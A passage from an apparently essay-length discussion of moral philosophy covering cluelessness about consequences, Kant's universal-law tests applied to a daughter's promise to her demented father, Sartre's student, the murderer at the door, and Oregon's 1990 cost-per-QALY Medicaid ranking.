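Her main example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that gives away bed nets. Charity evaluators recommend it largely because it prevents deaths among children under five. But saving children also affects the size of the population, both because many of them will have children and because parents may have fewer children when more survive. People disagree about whether the world has too many people or too few. Outside funding for health care may also make governments less likely to provide it and citizens less likely to demand it.

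These effects could be larger than the direct benefit, and the principle of indifference doesn't apply to them. The arguments that the world is overpopulated and the arguments that it is underpopulated are not symmetrical, so we can't give the two sides equal weight merely because the debate is unresolved.

Suppose a donation does 10 units of direct good, and its effect on population is worth either +100 or −100. If you are 50% confident that the population effect is good, the expected value of donating is +10. At 45% it is zero, and at 40% it is −10. Few people could say why they were 50% confident rather than 40%, but that difference determines whether donating is better than not donating.

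Greaves notes that everyday decisions have the same structure. People choose a degree, take a job or decide to have children when there are good arguments on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Most aren't paralysed, because they are used to deciding somewhat arbitrarily. She therefore suspects that potential donors either worry too much or are troubled by something other than these three conditions.

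Friederich thinks the problem is less serious for attempts to do good in the near future. He distinguishes robust causes, which work in many different conditions, from causes that work only if many other things happen to be in place. A light switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather. Helping an old lady might lead to the conception of a particular child, but only in combination with countless other events, so it is arbitrary to single out the help as the cause. Cluelessness is usually complex when we have reason to think that an act robustly causes important effects we cannot foresee. Friederich warns that people who deliberately try to shape the far future face this difficulty too, and that their efforts are prone to backfire.

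*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes. Even helping someone across the road has some systematic tendencies, since it might make onlookers kinder or make drivers late and irritable. We ignore these effects because they seem small, but that doesn't show that they cancel out.

### Imprecise probabilities

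If no single probability is justified, perhaps people should not have one. On the imprecise view, someone who cannot choose between 30% and 70% should represent her uncertainty by the whole range. In the donation example, the expected value would then run from −30 to +50, and she would need some rule for acting on it. Greaves considers three:

| Rule | What it implies for the donor |
|---|---|
| An act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range. | She may donate or not. |
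| An act is permissible only if no alternative is better on any probability in the range. | Both donating and not donating are wrong. |
| An act is definitely permissible if the whole range supports it, and definitely wrong if the whole range opposes it. Otherwise there is no fact of the matter. | It is indeterminate whether she may donate. |

None of these rules tells her what to do. Greaves finds the third the most promising explanation of why such choices feel uncomfortable. A person who must either donate or not wants to act on the facts about what is permissible, and those facts are unsettled. Under the first rule, she could simply pick, as she might between two identical tins of soup.

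DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, defends the much more sweeping conclusion that considerations of total impartial good never justify us in preferring one act to another. He argues that there are many possible consequences we haven't thought of, and that we understand the rest only very coarsely. On his view, we should therefore not assign precise expected values to acts or force ourselves to compare them by a best guess.

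Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, objects that imprecise probabilities lead to excessive scepticism of this sort. He prefers to call our probabilities fragile, meaning that further evidence or thought could easily change them a lot. A fragile estimate can still guide a decision someone has to make today. This seems to describe the daughter better, since she can say that her father will probably settle while knowing that one conversation with his doctor might change her mind. But Lewis's view does not make her estimate more accurate.

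In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) try to keep imprecise probabilities while still offering guidance on how to act. They develop the intuition that a donor should act on the lives she can foresee saving and set aside speculation about population growth. In the "bottom-up" version of their theory, she ignores each beneficiary for whom she is clueless about which act is better, and adds up the effects on the others. In the "top-down" version, she looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom she can say which act is better overall. The pseudonymous essay *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends the bottom-up version as a person-centred response.

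Bracketing would let the daughter ignore her distant descendants but would not settle her question. On her original figures, her father is better off at home even if he is sure to settle elsewhere, and the household is better off if he moves, so she is not clueless about any of them separately. But which option is better for all of them together depends on whether his chance of settling is above 62.5%, and her estimate runs from 45% to 75%. The top-down version does not settle it either, because home care is better for one of the largest groups, which includes her father, while moving him is better for another, which is the household alone.

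The top-down version can also rank three acts in a circle, with the first better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first. Its answers may also depend on whether the theory counts benefits by person or by place and time. So the proposal is promising, but no one could rely on it as a method yet.

### Whether there is anything to know

Talk of cluelessness suggests that there are facts about what would have happened if we had acted differently, even if nobody can discover them. Lenman remarked in passing that there may be no such facts, and Hájek (2024) argues for this in detail in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*. Suppose you help an old lady when you could have gone to the pub. Going to the pub has no actual consequences, because you didn't go. A consequentialist must therefore compare what happened with what would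 have happened if you had gone.

Hájek argues that if the world contains chance events, there is no fact about how they would have turned out. Someone might have tossed a coin after you arrived, but it isn't true that the coin would have landed heads, or that it would have landed tails. The same applies to every conception and every later event that depends on it.

Strict determinism does not help much, because "going to the pub" is too vague a description to determine a single future. You might have arrived 17 or 18 milliseconds after a certain moment, and that difference could change who is born for the rest of history. Even a perfect description of your arrival would leave out the rest of the world, which also affects what follows.

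Hájek adds a problem he calls clumsiness. Suppose God told you that arriving at 17 milliseconds would lead to a world full of saints, and arriving at 18 milliseconds to a world full of tyrants. You would no longer be clueless, but you still could not choose between the two, because nobody can control their movements that precisely.

His argument also casts doubt on Bergström's lottery example, in which the right act was to buy the winning ticket, number 4711. If Bergström had bought it, the draw might have gone differently, so it may not be true that the ticket would have won. In that case, applying the Principle of Utility to what would have happened doesn't determine which act was right, so there was no right answer for Bergström to miss.

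Some philosophers think there are basic facts about what every unperformed act would have led to, and Hájek admits that their view deserves to be taken seriously. But one of his examples suggests that such facts are the wrong thing to focus on anyway. A psychopath wires a doomsday device to destroy the world if a fair coin lands heads. Setting up the device is obviously wrong, even though it isn't true that billions of people would die if he did so, only that they might.

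His remedy is to define rightness by probabilities. Nobody can predict where a single ball dropped onto a board of pegs will land, but thousands of balls will form a heap beneath the point of release. If that point moves to the left, so does the heap. Similarly, nobody knows the full consequences of giving to Oxfam or of going on a killing spree, but we can be nearly certain that the killing spree has the lower expected value, even if we don't know either value.

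This seems the right way to formulate the Principle of Utility, and it explains why people are so confident about easy cases. Hájek grants that many cases are harder, and he doubts Greaves's use of the principle of indifference even in simple ones. He also thinks complex cluelessness is really indeterminacy, because a person whose probabilities are too vague to rank her options is not missing a fact that God could tell her. The distinction makes little practical difference to the daughter, since she has no ranking either way.

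### Whether ignorance counts against the principle

Some consequentialists accept that we are ignorant of the consequences of our actions but deny that this matters to the truth of their theory. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with general scepticism. A sceptic may say that we can't know whether the external world exists, but few people conclude that it doesn't. Dorsey argues that our ignorance of consequences similarly should not lead us to conclude that they don't determine what is right.

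An example supports him. Suppose you have to push a lever left or right. One direction will save the world and the other will destroy it, but you have no idea which is which. You would wish you knew more, but you would not conclude that the fate of the world is morally unimportant.

This reply defends the principle as a criterion of rightness, but the application model needs a principle that people can use. The comparison with scepticism also helps less than it seems to. Most people who hear the sceptic's argument still believe in tables and chairs and can still find them, whereas everyone who thinks about the far future accepts that we are ignorant of it.

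Joe Slater (2026), writing in *The Journal of Ethics*, discusses the option of accepting widespread ignorance. He also points out that the argument does not affect "closed scenarios", where the description of the case rules out distant effects. If a trolley problem stipulated that the world ends an hour later, for example, a consequentialist could give a definite verdict. Slater expects few people to be satisfied by either response, and he thinks their dissatisfaction may reveal what they demand of a moral theory. People who want a theory to help them decide would have little use for a verdict about a world that ends in an hour.

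Lenman's conclusion is too strong for another reason. MIT OpenCourseWare replies that a human life does not become less valuable because other lives are also at stake. The good of saving a child is tiny compared with everything that may follow, but it is as large as it would be if little else were at stake. As long as the rest is symmetrical, the child's life is a reason to act. The argument from simple cluelessness therefore gives people little reason to distrust the Principle of Utility in everyday decisions. Complex cluelessness, and the daughter's more ordinary ignorance about the next two years, are better reasons to distrust it.

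### Other moral theories

People who reject utilitarianism still face this problem. Greaves notes that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, and Hájek says the same of theories based on duty and virtue. Someone who believes in keeping promises will usually allow people to break one to prevent a disaster, so she needs some idea of what will happen if they keep it. A surgeon who wants to be charitable still has to know whether an operation will help her patient.

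Theories that forbid causing harm may have a special difficulty. According to Friederich, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have argued that such theories threaten to paralyse us. Almost anything we do will eventually lead to serious harm to somebody, so a strict ban on causing harm seems to forbid almost everything. Defenders of the ban could limit it to harm people intend or can foresee, but they then have to explain why unforeseeable harm doesn't count.

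The problem is still worse for the Principle of Utility than for its rivals, because the principle gives people no other basis for deciding when their forecasts fail. On Ross's view, the daughter's promise counts in favour of home care whatever happens in the next century, although she still has to estimate how badly keeping it would harm her children. Kant's borrower can work out that his lying promise is wrong without forecasting its actual effects. But Kant also thought people have a duty to help others, and fulfilling it requires judging what will help.

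## Whether the Categorical Imperative gives a definite answer

Unlike the Principle of Utility, the Categorical Imperative lets Kant's borrower find out that his lying promise is wrong without forecasting its effects. But Kant wrote the borrower's maxim for him, whereas the daughter who promised never to put her father in a care home would have to write her own. The answer she got would depend heavily on how she worded it.

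### The two contradiction tests

Someone applying the Categorical Imperative would state her maxim and imagine a world in which everyone acts on it. If nobody could act on the maxim in that world, it involves what commentators call a contradiction in conception. If people could act on it but she could not rationally will to live by it in that world, it involves a contradiction in the will.

The first test yields perfect duties, which forbid a kind of act altogether. The second yields looser, imperfect duties, which require people to adopt an aim. Kant gave four examples in the *Groundwork*.

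| | Duty to oneself | Duty to others |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction in conception | Not to kill oneself to escape misery | Not to make lying promises |
| Contradiction in the will | To develop one's talents | To help other people |

The lying promise is the most convincing of Kant's four examples. His argument against suicide is that self-love exists to preserve life, so a law by which self-love led people to end their lives would contradict itself. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, replies that a suicidal man need not care what self-love is for. He wants his misery to end, and it would still end if everyone in his position did the same.

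Kant claimed that any rational person wills to develop all her talents, but nobody has time to develop them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Kant's moral philosophy suggests a more modest argument. Someone who wants to spend his life enjoying himself still needs other people to have learned to grow food and build pianos, so he cannot will a world in which nobody develops any talents.

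In the second test, the daughter should ask whether willing the imagined world conflicts with something she has to will anyway, such as having the means to carry out her plans, not whether she would like that world. This makes the test different from the Golden Rule, though the two are easy to confuse. O'Neill, in *Consistency in action* (1985), contrasts Kant's test with rules that make right and wrong depend on what somebody wants.

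If a maxim passes both tests, a person may act on it but doesn't have to. To show that she must do something, she would have to show that the maxim of not doing it fails at least one of them.

### Three descriptions of one decision

Each maxim in the table is an honest, though incomplete, description of what the daughter would be doing if she moved her father.

| Maxim | Could everyone act on it? | Could she will that? | Verdict |
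|---|---|---|---|
| I will break a promise when keeping it is burdensome, in order to be rid of the burden. | No | | Wrong, without exception |
| I will stop looking after anyone who depends on me when it exhausts me, in order to rest. | Yes | No | Wrong, as a breach of the duty to help |
| When my father has dementia and can't release me from my promise, and caring for him at home is harming my children in a way neither of us foresaw, I will move him to a good home nearby, in order to protect them. | Yes | Apparently | Permissible |

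A promise that people keep only when it suits them gives nobody any assurance, so the first world would contain no real promises to break. In the second world, nurses and care-home staff would also stop providing care when they were tired. The daughter will probably need care when she is old, so she cannot rationally will that everyone stop when tired. The third maxim describes an exception that parents could know about in advance. A promise with that exception would still protect a parent whose child simply found him inconvenient, so people would go on making such promises.

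She could make the maxim even more specific by adding her father's name and today's date. Nobody else could then act on it, and a law that applies only once can't damage any practice. The maxim would pass even if her purpose was to turn his bedroom into a study.

Anscombe (1958) raised the problem of relevant descriptions in *Modern Moral Philosophy*. She called Kant's rule "useless" unless we first specify which descriptions of an action are relevant to its maxim. She thought Kant felt so strongly about lying that it never occurred to him to describe a lie as anything else.

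She made the same objection to Mill's secondary principles. Nearly any act that falls under one of them will fall under others if it is described differently. O'Neill, in *Acting on Principle*, adds that theories of rational choice have a similar difficulty, because they assume people can list all their options. When the daughter calculated welfare, she compared keeping her father at home with moving him, but each of those options covers dozens of different arrangements.

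Even if she settles on the third maxim, she may not have her answer. Suppose she considers the opposite maxim: "When my father relies on my promise and is frightened of strangers, I will keep him at home, in order to keep my word." That maxim also seems to pass both tests. If it does, she is permitted either to move him or to keep him at home.

### Hegel's charge of emptiness

G. W. F. Hegel thought the test could give no answers without a value brought in from elsewhere. In *Elements of the Philosophy of Right* (1821), he argued that a contradiction has to be a contradiction with something. If everyone stole, there would be no property, but a world without property is not contradictory. Universal theft contradicts something only if we already assume that there ought to be property. Kleingeld (2017), in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, notes that G. A. Tittel had already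 made a similar complaint in 1786, a year after the *Groundwork* appeared.

Kant gives the example of a man who considers keeping a deposit that someone left with him. Korsgaard agrees with Hegel that a world without deposits is consistent, but she argues that the man cannot rationally will such a world while planning to get money by using the deposit system. The conflict is between his plan and the universal version of it, so Kant need not assume that deposits are good.

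Her reply works well against cheats, because they depend on practices that other people maintain. O'Neill also observes that critics often accuse Kant's principle of being both empty and too rigid, although a principle that prescribes nothing cannot be too rigid. The daughter's three maxims suggest how both complaints arise. The test looks rigid if we consider only the first description, and empty if we may choose any description we like.

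### Harmless maxims that fail and wrongful ones that pass

A false positive is a harmless maxim that fails the test. Suppose a woman swims at seven on Sunday mornings in order to have the pool to herself. If everyone did this, the pool would be packed, so her plan works only because other people don't copy it. In that respect she is like the borrower, but she has done nothing wrong. (Participants in the fishing experiments mostly avoided this mistake by considering how many people would want to do the same.)

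The British philosopher F. H. Bradley thought that even charity would fail the Categorical Imperative's test. If everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor left to help, so the maxim of helping them would destroy what it depends on. Korsgaard answers that a person who helps the poor wants to relieve their poverty, and that a world without poverty would satisfy that purpose better.

Competition raises a similar worry, because a chess player puts her own success ahead of her opponent's. Kleingeld replies that the player pursues her interests within rules her opponent accepts, and that she can easily will that he tries to win too, since the game would hardly work if he didn't.

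False negatives, which are wrongful maxims that pass the test, are more worrying. Korsgaard's example is the maxim of killing babies who cry more than average at night, in order to get enough sleep. Everyone could do this. Lying promises would stop working if everyone made them, but killing works however many people do it, because it depends on the laws of nature and not on a practice.

The second test might rule out this maxim, but only through a duty that leaves people some latitude and that the law cannot enforce. A parent who refrains from killing her baby is not being generous, so a theory that forbade the killing only in this way would give the right answer for the wrong reason.

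### O'Neill on the agent's own maxim

O'Neill answers the problem of descriptions by arguing that only some true descriptions of an act state its maxim. Marcia Baron, in *Reading Onora O'Neill*, quotes her account of a maxim as the underlying intention that "guides and controls other more specific intentions". (O'Neill later stopped using the word "intention" for this.) On this view, the daughter has to find out which principle she would really be acting on, and can't just write one that passes the test.

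She could do this by imagining different details. She would make the same decision on a different date, so the date is not part of her maxim. If she would still move her father even if her children were thriving, then protecting them is not part of it either, and the first or second description may be closer to the truth. The same method helps the Sunday swimmer, who would go on Tuesdays if the pool were empty then. Her maxim is to swim when the pool is quiet, and everyone could act on that by spreading out.

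This deals with invented details, but it requires people to know their own motives, and Kant doubted that they do. In a passage the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he wrote that what counts is the "inner principles, which one does not see". The daughter is exhausted and may sincerely believe she is thinking only of her children. Her real principle may also be too general to help. If it is simply to protect her children, it leaves out the promise, and she would need something like Herman's rules of moral salience to know that she should include it.

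O'Neill's account also changes the question the test answers. Suppose the daughter's brother made the same promise and would move their father to the same home on the same day, but only so he could sell the house. They would be acting on different maxims, and hers might pass while his failed. The test determines whether her reason for moving her father is good enough, which is not quite the same question as whether he should move.

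O'Neill wrote that the Categorical Imperative distinguishes acts that have moral worth from acts that lack it. Baron doubts this, because a shopkeeper who treats customers honestly to protect his reputation acts on a maxim that everyone could share, but Kant gave him no moral credit for it. If Baron is right, passing the test shows that an act is permissible, but not whether the agent deserves praise.

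### Korsgaard and Kleingeld on the contradiction

Philosophers also disagree about what sort of contradiction to look for. Korsgaard distinguishes three readings. On the logical reading, the universal version of a wrongful maxim is inconceivable. On the teleological reading, it conflicts with the natural purpose of some instinct or kind of action. On the practical reading, which she defends, it would defeat the agent's own purpose. For example, the borrower wants money, and he could not get it with a promise that nobody would believe.

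The practical reading can rule out some kinds of violence. Suppose a man plans to murder a rival for a job. If everyone got jobs this way, the next person who wanted his job would murder him. He wants to keep the job, so universalizing his maxim would defeat his purpose. Korsgaard thinks this holds for most goods, because wanting something normally includes wanting to be secure in having it.

Korsgaard admits that this doesn't work for revenge. Someone who kills out of hatred wants his enemy dead, not a lasting benefit, and he would get what he wants even if everyone did the same. It also doesn't obviously work for a parent who kills a child for crying at night in order to sleep, since the parent, as an adult, would be in no danger if everyone did this. Korsgaard thinks Kant's test suits selfishness and unfairness best, and that these tempt ordinary people far more often than murder does.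 That is probably true, but it means that people must judge the most serious wrongs by some other standard.

Kleingeld thinks these readings overlook the word "simultaneously" in Kant's instruction to act only on a maxim that we can simultaneously will as a universal law. According to Kleingeld, the contradiction is between willing the maxim as one's own and willing it as everyone's. It is like willing that I eat chocolate and also that nobody eats chocolate. The borrower wills to get money by a lying promise while also willing a world in which nobody can get money that way.

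Kleingeld's reading is attractive partly because the borrower does not have to predict the effects of false promising. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) says of the example that so much false promising would destroy trust, which sounds like a prediction. On Kleingeld's account, trust does not have to wear away, because nobody can make a promise to repay money if everyone knows that people who need money never mean such promises.

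Kleingeld's account of the person who never helps others is less satisfying. She takes his maxim to include wanting help when he needs it, and he can't consistently want that and also want a world where nobody helps. She acknowledges that a proud man who would neither give nor accept help avoids this contradiction, but adds that his maxim may well run into other difficulties.

The two interpretations seem to disagree about the daughter's first maxim. On Kleingeld's reading it fails, because she wills both to break a promise and that there be a world in which nobody can make one. On Korsgaard's reading it may pass. The daughter's purpose is to get rid of a burden, and in a world without promises she would be free to move her father, just as the charitable person gets what she wants in a world without poverty. Korsgaard could reply that the daughter also promised in order to reassure him, and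 that she couldn't reassure him with a promise in that world. But she made the promise sincerely, long before she thought of breaking it, so reassuring him is not her purpose now.

Neither philosopher discusses a case quite like this one, and either might have an answer to it. Other philosophers prefer the older, logical reading, and *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative* (Stapleford, 2007) argues that it is more faithful to what Kant wrote. So even after the daughter has found her maxim, her verdict may depend on a decades-old dispute among Kant scholars.

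### Wood and Parfit

Allen Wood thinks people have expected too much of the formula of universal law. In *Kantian Ethics* (2008), he treats it as Kant's first and most abstract statement of the Categorical Imperative, which the later formulas develop. Kant's four examples show what is wrong with particular maxims, each of which conflicts with a recognised duty. On Wood's view, Kant never meant the formula as a general test of maxims. If so, its false positives and false negatives would not count against Kant.

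Kant's later practice supports Wood. Korsgaard notes that Kant relied mostly on the formula of humanity when he set out the duties of virtue in *The Metaphysics of Morals*. But Kant also called the universal law question the shortest way to find out whether a lying promise is permissible, and he described ordinary people asking it when they were deciding what to do, so he seems to have expected it to work for more than four maxims. Either way, Wood's defence doesn't help the daughter, because her promise was sincere and not much like any of the four examples.

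In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit considered an egoist who saves a drowning child because he hopes for a reward. His maxim is to do whatever is best for himself, which nobody could rationally will as a universal law, but saving the child is plainly not wrong. Parfit concluded that we should stop using maxims to decide which acts are wrong. He proposed revising Kant's formula to require that everyone follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will.

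This means the daughter doesn't need to discover her real maxim. She has to ask which principle about promises to parents everyone could rationally accept, including parents who may develop dementia and grandchildren who may suffer for it. A principle containing her father's name would be useless, since she needs one that everyone can follow.

But in revising the formula, Parfit gives up Kant's hope that a person could find a contradiction in her own will without first deciding what everyone has reason to want. She must now judge how strong people's reasons are and whether one person's reasons could outweigh another's, and much of her original disagreement with her brother may reappear in those judgments. Parfit also argued that his formula leads to a kind of rule-consequentialism close to Hooker's, which he welcomed as a sign that the best theories converge. A Kantian may think instead that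 he has removed what was distinctive about Kant, particularly the link between an act's rightness and the principle the person acts on.

### Sartre's student and the formula of humanity

The formula of humanity deals much better with the crying babies and the revenge killing. Anyone who kills a child to get some sleep fails to treat that child as an end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, this formula is why most philosophers who like Kant's ethics are drawn to it. But people still have to judge what counts as using someone "merely as a means". The best-known illustration is a story Jean-Paul Sartre told in his 1945 lecture *Existentialism Is a Humanism*.

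During the German occupation of France, a student asked Sartre for advice. The student wanted to join the Free French in England to avenge his brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. But his mother lived alone with him, had separated from a husband who was inclined to collaborate, and found her only comfort in him. He would certainly help her by staying, but if he left, he might get stuck in a camp in Spain or spend the war filling in forms.

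Sartre argued that Kant's ethics could not settle whether his student should stay with his mother or leave to fight. If the student stayed, he would treat his mother as an end but risk treating the people who fought on his behalf as means. If he left, the reverse would be true. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose.

On the encyclopedia's reading of Kant's formula of humanity, we use a person permissibly when she could, as a rational agent, consent to how we treat her. A student who stays home with his mother instead of going to war may benefit from the fighting, but he has not tricked or forced anyone into it, and many soldiers would accept that some sons have to look after their mothers. If he leaves, he disappoints his mother terribly, but he isn't using her for anything. But if he told her he needed money for medicine and spent it on his passage to England, he would be using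 her. The formula definitely rules out that lie, whatever he decides about the war.

Neither staying nor leaving seems to use anyone merely as a means. But the formula also tells the student to treat people as ends, which includes taking account of their aims and helping with some of them. His mother and the fighters both have a claim on him, and the formula doesn't rank their claims. So Sartre was probably right that it leaves the student to choose, though not because every choice would break it. A Kantian could add that both choices are permissible, and that this is no reason for the student to despair of morality.

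Someone could object that Sartre's student is exploiting the Free French fighters if he stays with his mother and lets them take all the risk. Whether this amounts to using them merely as a means depends on what they could reasonably expect of a man in his position. To answer that, he has to judge how much his mother needs him and how badly the Free French need recruits.

The daughter is in a similar position. She would not be using her father by moving him to a home, unless her real motive was to get his house or his savings. But she has to ask whether he could consent to the move. When he asked for the promise, he plainly wanted to rule the move out, but he may never have imagined that keeping the promise would harm his grandchildren. Her children are ends in themselves too, and they never agreed to the arrangement at home.

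### What Kant left to judgment

Kant expected some of this. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he explained why no set of rules can be complete. A rule does not settle whether a case falls under it. We could add a second rule for applying the first, but then someone would have to decide whether the case falls under the second rule, and so on without end. He concluded that judgment is "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught".

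The daughter could run into this regress quickly. She might adopt the rule that a promise lapses when circumstances change radically. To apply it, she needs to know whether her father's dementia counts as a radical change, so she might add that a change is radical if neither person foresaw it. But they both knew that old people often become confused, and he may have asked for the promise because of that. She would then need a further rule about how clearly they had to foresee the change.

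Kant thought that examples could train judgment, and he compared them to the frame that supports a child learning to walk. But O'Neill stresses that people still need principles to see what an example teaches.

Imperfect duties leave the answer open in a different way. A person may know that she has a duty to help others and still not know whom to help or how much, because the duty doesn't specify this. Kant wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that people may limit one such duty by another, such as love of one's neighbour in general by love of one's parents, but may not ignore a duty whenever they feel like it. The daughter may therefore do less for strangers while she is caring for her father. Kant's example doesn't settle what she should do when her father's needs conflict with her children's.

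Kant left questions open even about perfect duties. In the *Doctrine of Virtue*, the second part of *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he condemned suicide as a crime, then asked whether a man with rabies did wrong by killing himself. The man knew that the disease was incurable and wanted to avoid harming other people in his madness. After condemning lying, Kant asked what to say to an author who wants to know whether you like his book. He answered neither question. He said that casuistry gives people practice in looking for the truth, but is not a science and does not teach them how to find an answer.

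## What to do when a clear verdict seems wrong

Kant held that it is wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is. This verdict is clear, but hardly anyone accepts it. When a clear verdict seems wrong, people have to give up either the principle or their own judgment of the case, unless they can find a mistake in the derivation.

### The murderer at the door

Kant discussed the case in *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy* (1797), a reply to the French writer Benjamin Constant. A friend is hiding in your house from a murderer, who asks you whether your friend is there. Kant assumed that you can't avoid answering yes or no, and held that you may not lie. His main reason was that a lie wrongs humanity in general, even if it hurts no particular person, because it makes people's statements less trustworthy and so weakens every right that depends on a contract.

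Kant also argued that lying to a murderer who asks where your friend is might go wrong. If you say that your friend has gone out, and he really has slipped out unnoticed, the murderer may run into him in the street, and people could then blame you for his death. This is a weak argument, since telling the truth is far more likely to get your friend killed.

Most modern Kantians think you may lie to the murderer, and they try to show that Kant's principle allows it. Korsgaard argues in *The Right to Lie* (1986) that the formula of universal law does. The murderer doesn't announce his plans, and he assumes you don't know he is a murderer. Even if everyone lied to murderers in this position, each murderer would still believe the lie, because he would think his disguise had worked. The formula of humanity is stricter, because nobody can agree to being deceived. Korsgaard concludes that it describes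 how people should treat one another in a decent world, and that they may sometimes depart from it when dealing with evil.

Wood thinks Kant was discussing only declarations, formal statements on which other people have a right to rely, such as testimony in court. On that reading, the essay covers far fewer lies than most readers assume. Either defence may be correct, but both save the Categorical Imperative by limiting or abandoning the verdict Kant drew from it. Kantians looked for another reading because people were certain that lying to the murderer is permissible.

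### The surgeon

Utilitarians have less room to reinterpret their principle. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) describes the usual test case for them, Transplant, in which a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy young man who has come in for a check-up.

Many utilitarians start by questioning the facts of the case. A real surgeon could never be sure of keeping the secret, and if word got out, frightened people would stay away from hospitals. The killing saves four lives on balance, so a 5% chance of discovery would outweigh that gain if discovery led to more than 80 deaths. That is a good reason for a real surgeon not to kill the young man. But it makes the young man's life depend on the surgeon's risk of getting caught, and anyone can remove that risk from the example by stipulating that nobody will ever find out.

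Hare gives a better reply with his two levels of moral thinking. A surgeon who was willing to consider such killings would be dangerous, so medical schools should teach students to be horrified by them. That horror suits real hospitals, but Hare would not expect it to be reliable in an imaginary one. Hooker, who judges acts by rules, can agree with most people that the killing is wrong, because a rule allowing it would do great harm if nearly everyone accepted it.

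Some consequentialists count a killing as a bad consequence in itself. If one killing is as bad as ten ordinary deaths, the surgeon does more harm than good by killing. But this view apparently requires approving of killing one patient to prevent five other murders, which most people also reject. The remaining option is to accept that the surgeon should kill in the case as described.

### What coherence requires

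Suppose a medical student is 40% confident that the Principle of Utility is true and 5% confident that the surgeon in Transplant ought to kill. The case stipulates all the relevant facts, so the principle entails the verdict. The verdict must therefore be at least as probable as the principle.

The student's two figures are therefore incoherent. She could lower her confidence in the principle to 5%, raise her confidence in the verdict to 40%, or set both to a figure in between, such as 20%. The laws of probability don't determine which she should choose.

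How much each belief should change depends on what supports it. Suppose she formed the two opinions independently, before she noticed that one entails the other. She would have given a 38% chance (0.40 × 0.95) to the principle being true and the verdict false. Once she sees that this is impossible, she can remove that 38% and scale up the probabilities of the remaining possibilities until they total 100%. The table shows the result for her and for two other people.

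| | Principle, before | Verdict, before | Principle, after | Verdict, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student | 40% | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| A committed utilitarian | 95% | 5% | 49% | 51% |
| Someone who thinks gut reactions to killing are worthless as evidence | 40% | 50% | 25% | 63% |

The student almost abandons the principle, because she was much surer about the case. The committed utilitarian ends up torn. So people who argue about whether to trust theories or cases are mostly arguing about how confident to be in each at the start, and especially about whether a strong reaction to a case deserves the confidence people place in it.

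Outside thought experiments, a principle entails a verdict only when combined with factual claims, so people can also doubt those claims. An official might be 40% confident that a health service should produce as much health as it can, but only 5% confident that it should put capping teeth ahead of removing inflamed appendixes. Her views are coherent if she thinks that, assuming the principle is true, the figures behind that ranking have at most a one in eight chance of being right.

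### Oregon's first list

A public commission in Oregon faced a choice of this kind in 1990. Three years earlier, the state had stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor Americans. Baker (1999), in *Cost-Effectiveness Articles*, describes the outcry when Medicaid then refused to pay for a bone-marrow transplant for Coby Howard, a boy with leukaemia. Legislators wanted a more defensible way to decide what to cover. They proposed to cover everyone below the federal poverty line and pay for it by covering fewer treatments.

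To choose the treatments, they set up a Health Services Commission of five doctors, a public health nurse, a social worker and four people representing patients and purchasers. The commission's first method ran as follows:

1. Panels of doctors estimated how likely each state of health was with a treatment and without it.
2. A telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians supplied a value for each state, where 0 was as bad as death and 1 was good health.
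3. The commission multiplied the average improvement by the number of years it would last, which gave the benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs).
4. It divided the cost of the treatment by this benefit and ranked some 1,600 services, with the lowest cost per QALY at the top.

The legislature would then decide how much to spend, and Medicaid would pay for everything above the point where the money ran out.

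Some of the rankings looked absurd. *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, by DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the scheme, reports that correcting teeth displaced by thumb-sucking ranked above treatments for some very serious conditions. CancerNetwork's *Oregon Implements Plan Using Prioritized List Medical Services* quotes the commission's chairman, an accountant, who called the list "disastrous" and complained that "the computer put diaper rash as a top health concern". Capping a tooth ranked nearly as high as surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal.

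David Eddy, a doctor who wrote about the list in 1991, thought some critics had forgotten about cost. As Baker explains, the state could cap 105 teeth for the price of one operation. Suppose a cap costs $40 and improves someone's quality of life by 0.08 for four years, which is 0.32 QALYs. The operation costs $4,200 and gives a woman 48 years at 0.7, or 33.6 QALYs. Both come to $125 per QALY, so the ranking counts 105 capped teeth as equal to her life. Haas and Hall argue more generally in *The Oregon Plan* that a treatment ranks high on such a list because an extra dollar spent on it buys more health, and that it may be much less important than treatments below it.

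People can object to this comparison without rejecting the Principle of Utility. They may doubt that a cap improves anyone's life by as much as 0.08. If the true figure is 0.01, it would take 840 caps to equal the operation. But someone who accepts every figure and still thinks no number of capped teeth can matter as much as a life rejects the principle.

The figures were bad. Budetti (1991), in *Medicaid Rationing in Oregon*, complained that the commission treated the charges billed to Medicaid as costs, and that hardly anyone had studied how well most treatments work. He called the result "pseudo-science". The quality scores were doubtful too. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1992), in *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, describes the Californian scale that Oregon adapted, on which wearing glasses took away about a tenth of the value of full health. This implies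 that someone with forty years to live would give up about four of them to be rid of their glasses, which few people would do.

*Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, by Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, provides the best evidence against the figures. It compares Oregon's lists with two sets of cost-effectiveness estimates. A rank correlation of 1 means two lists are in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

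| | Correlation with Oregon's own estimates | Correlation with estimates in published research |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 list | 0.99 | −0.08 |
| 1991 list | 0.06 | 0.39 |

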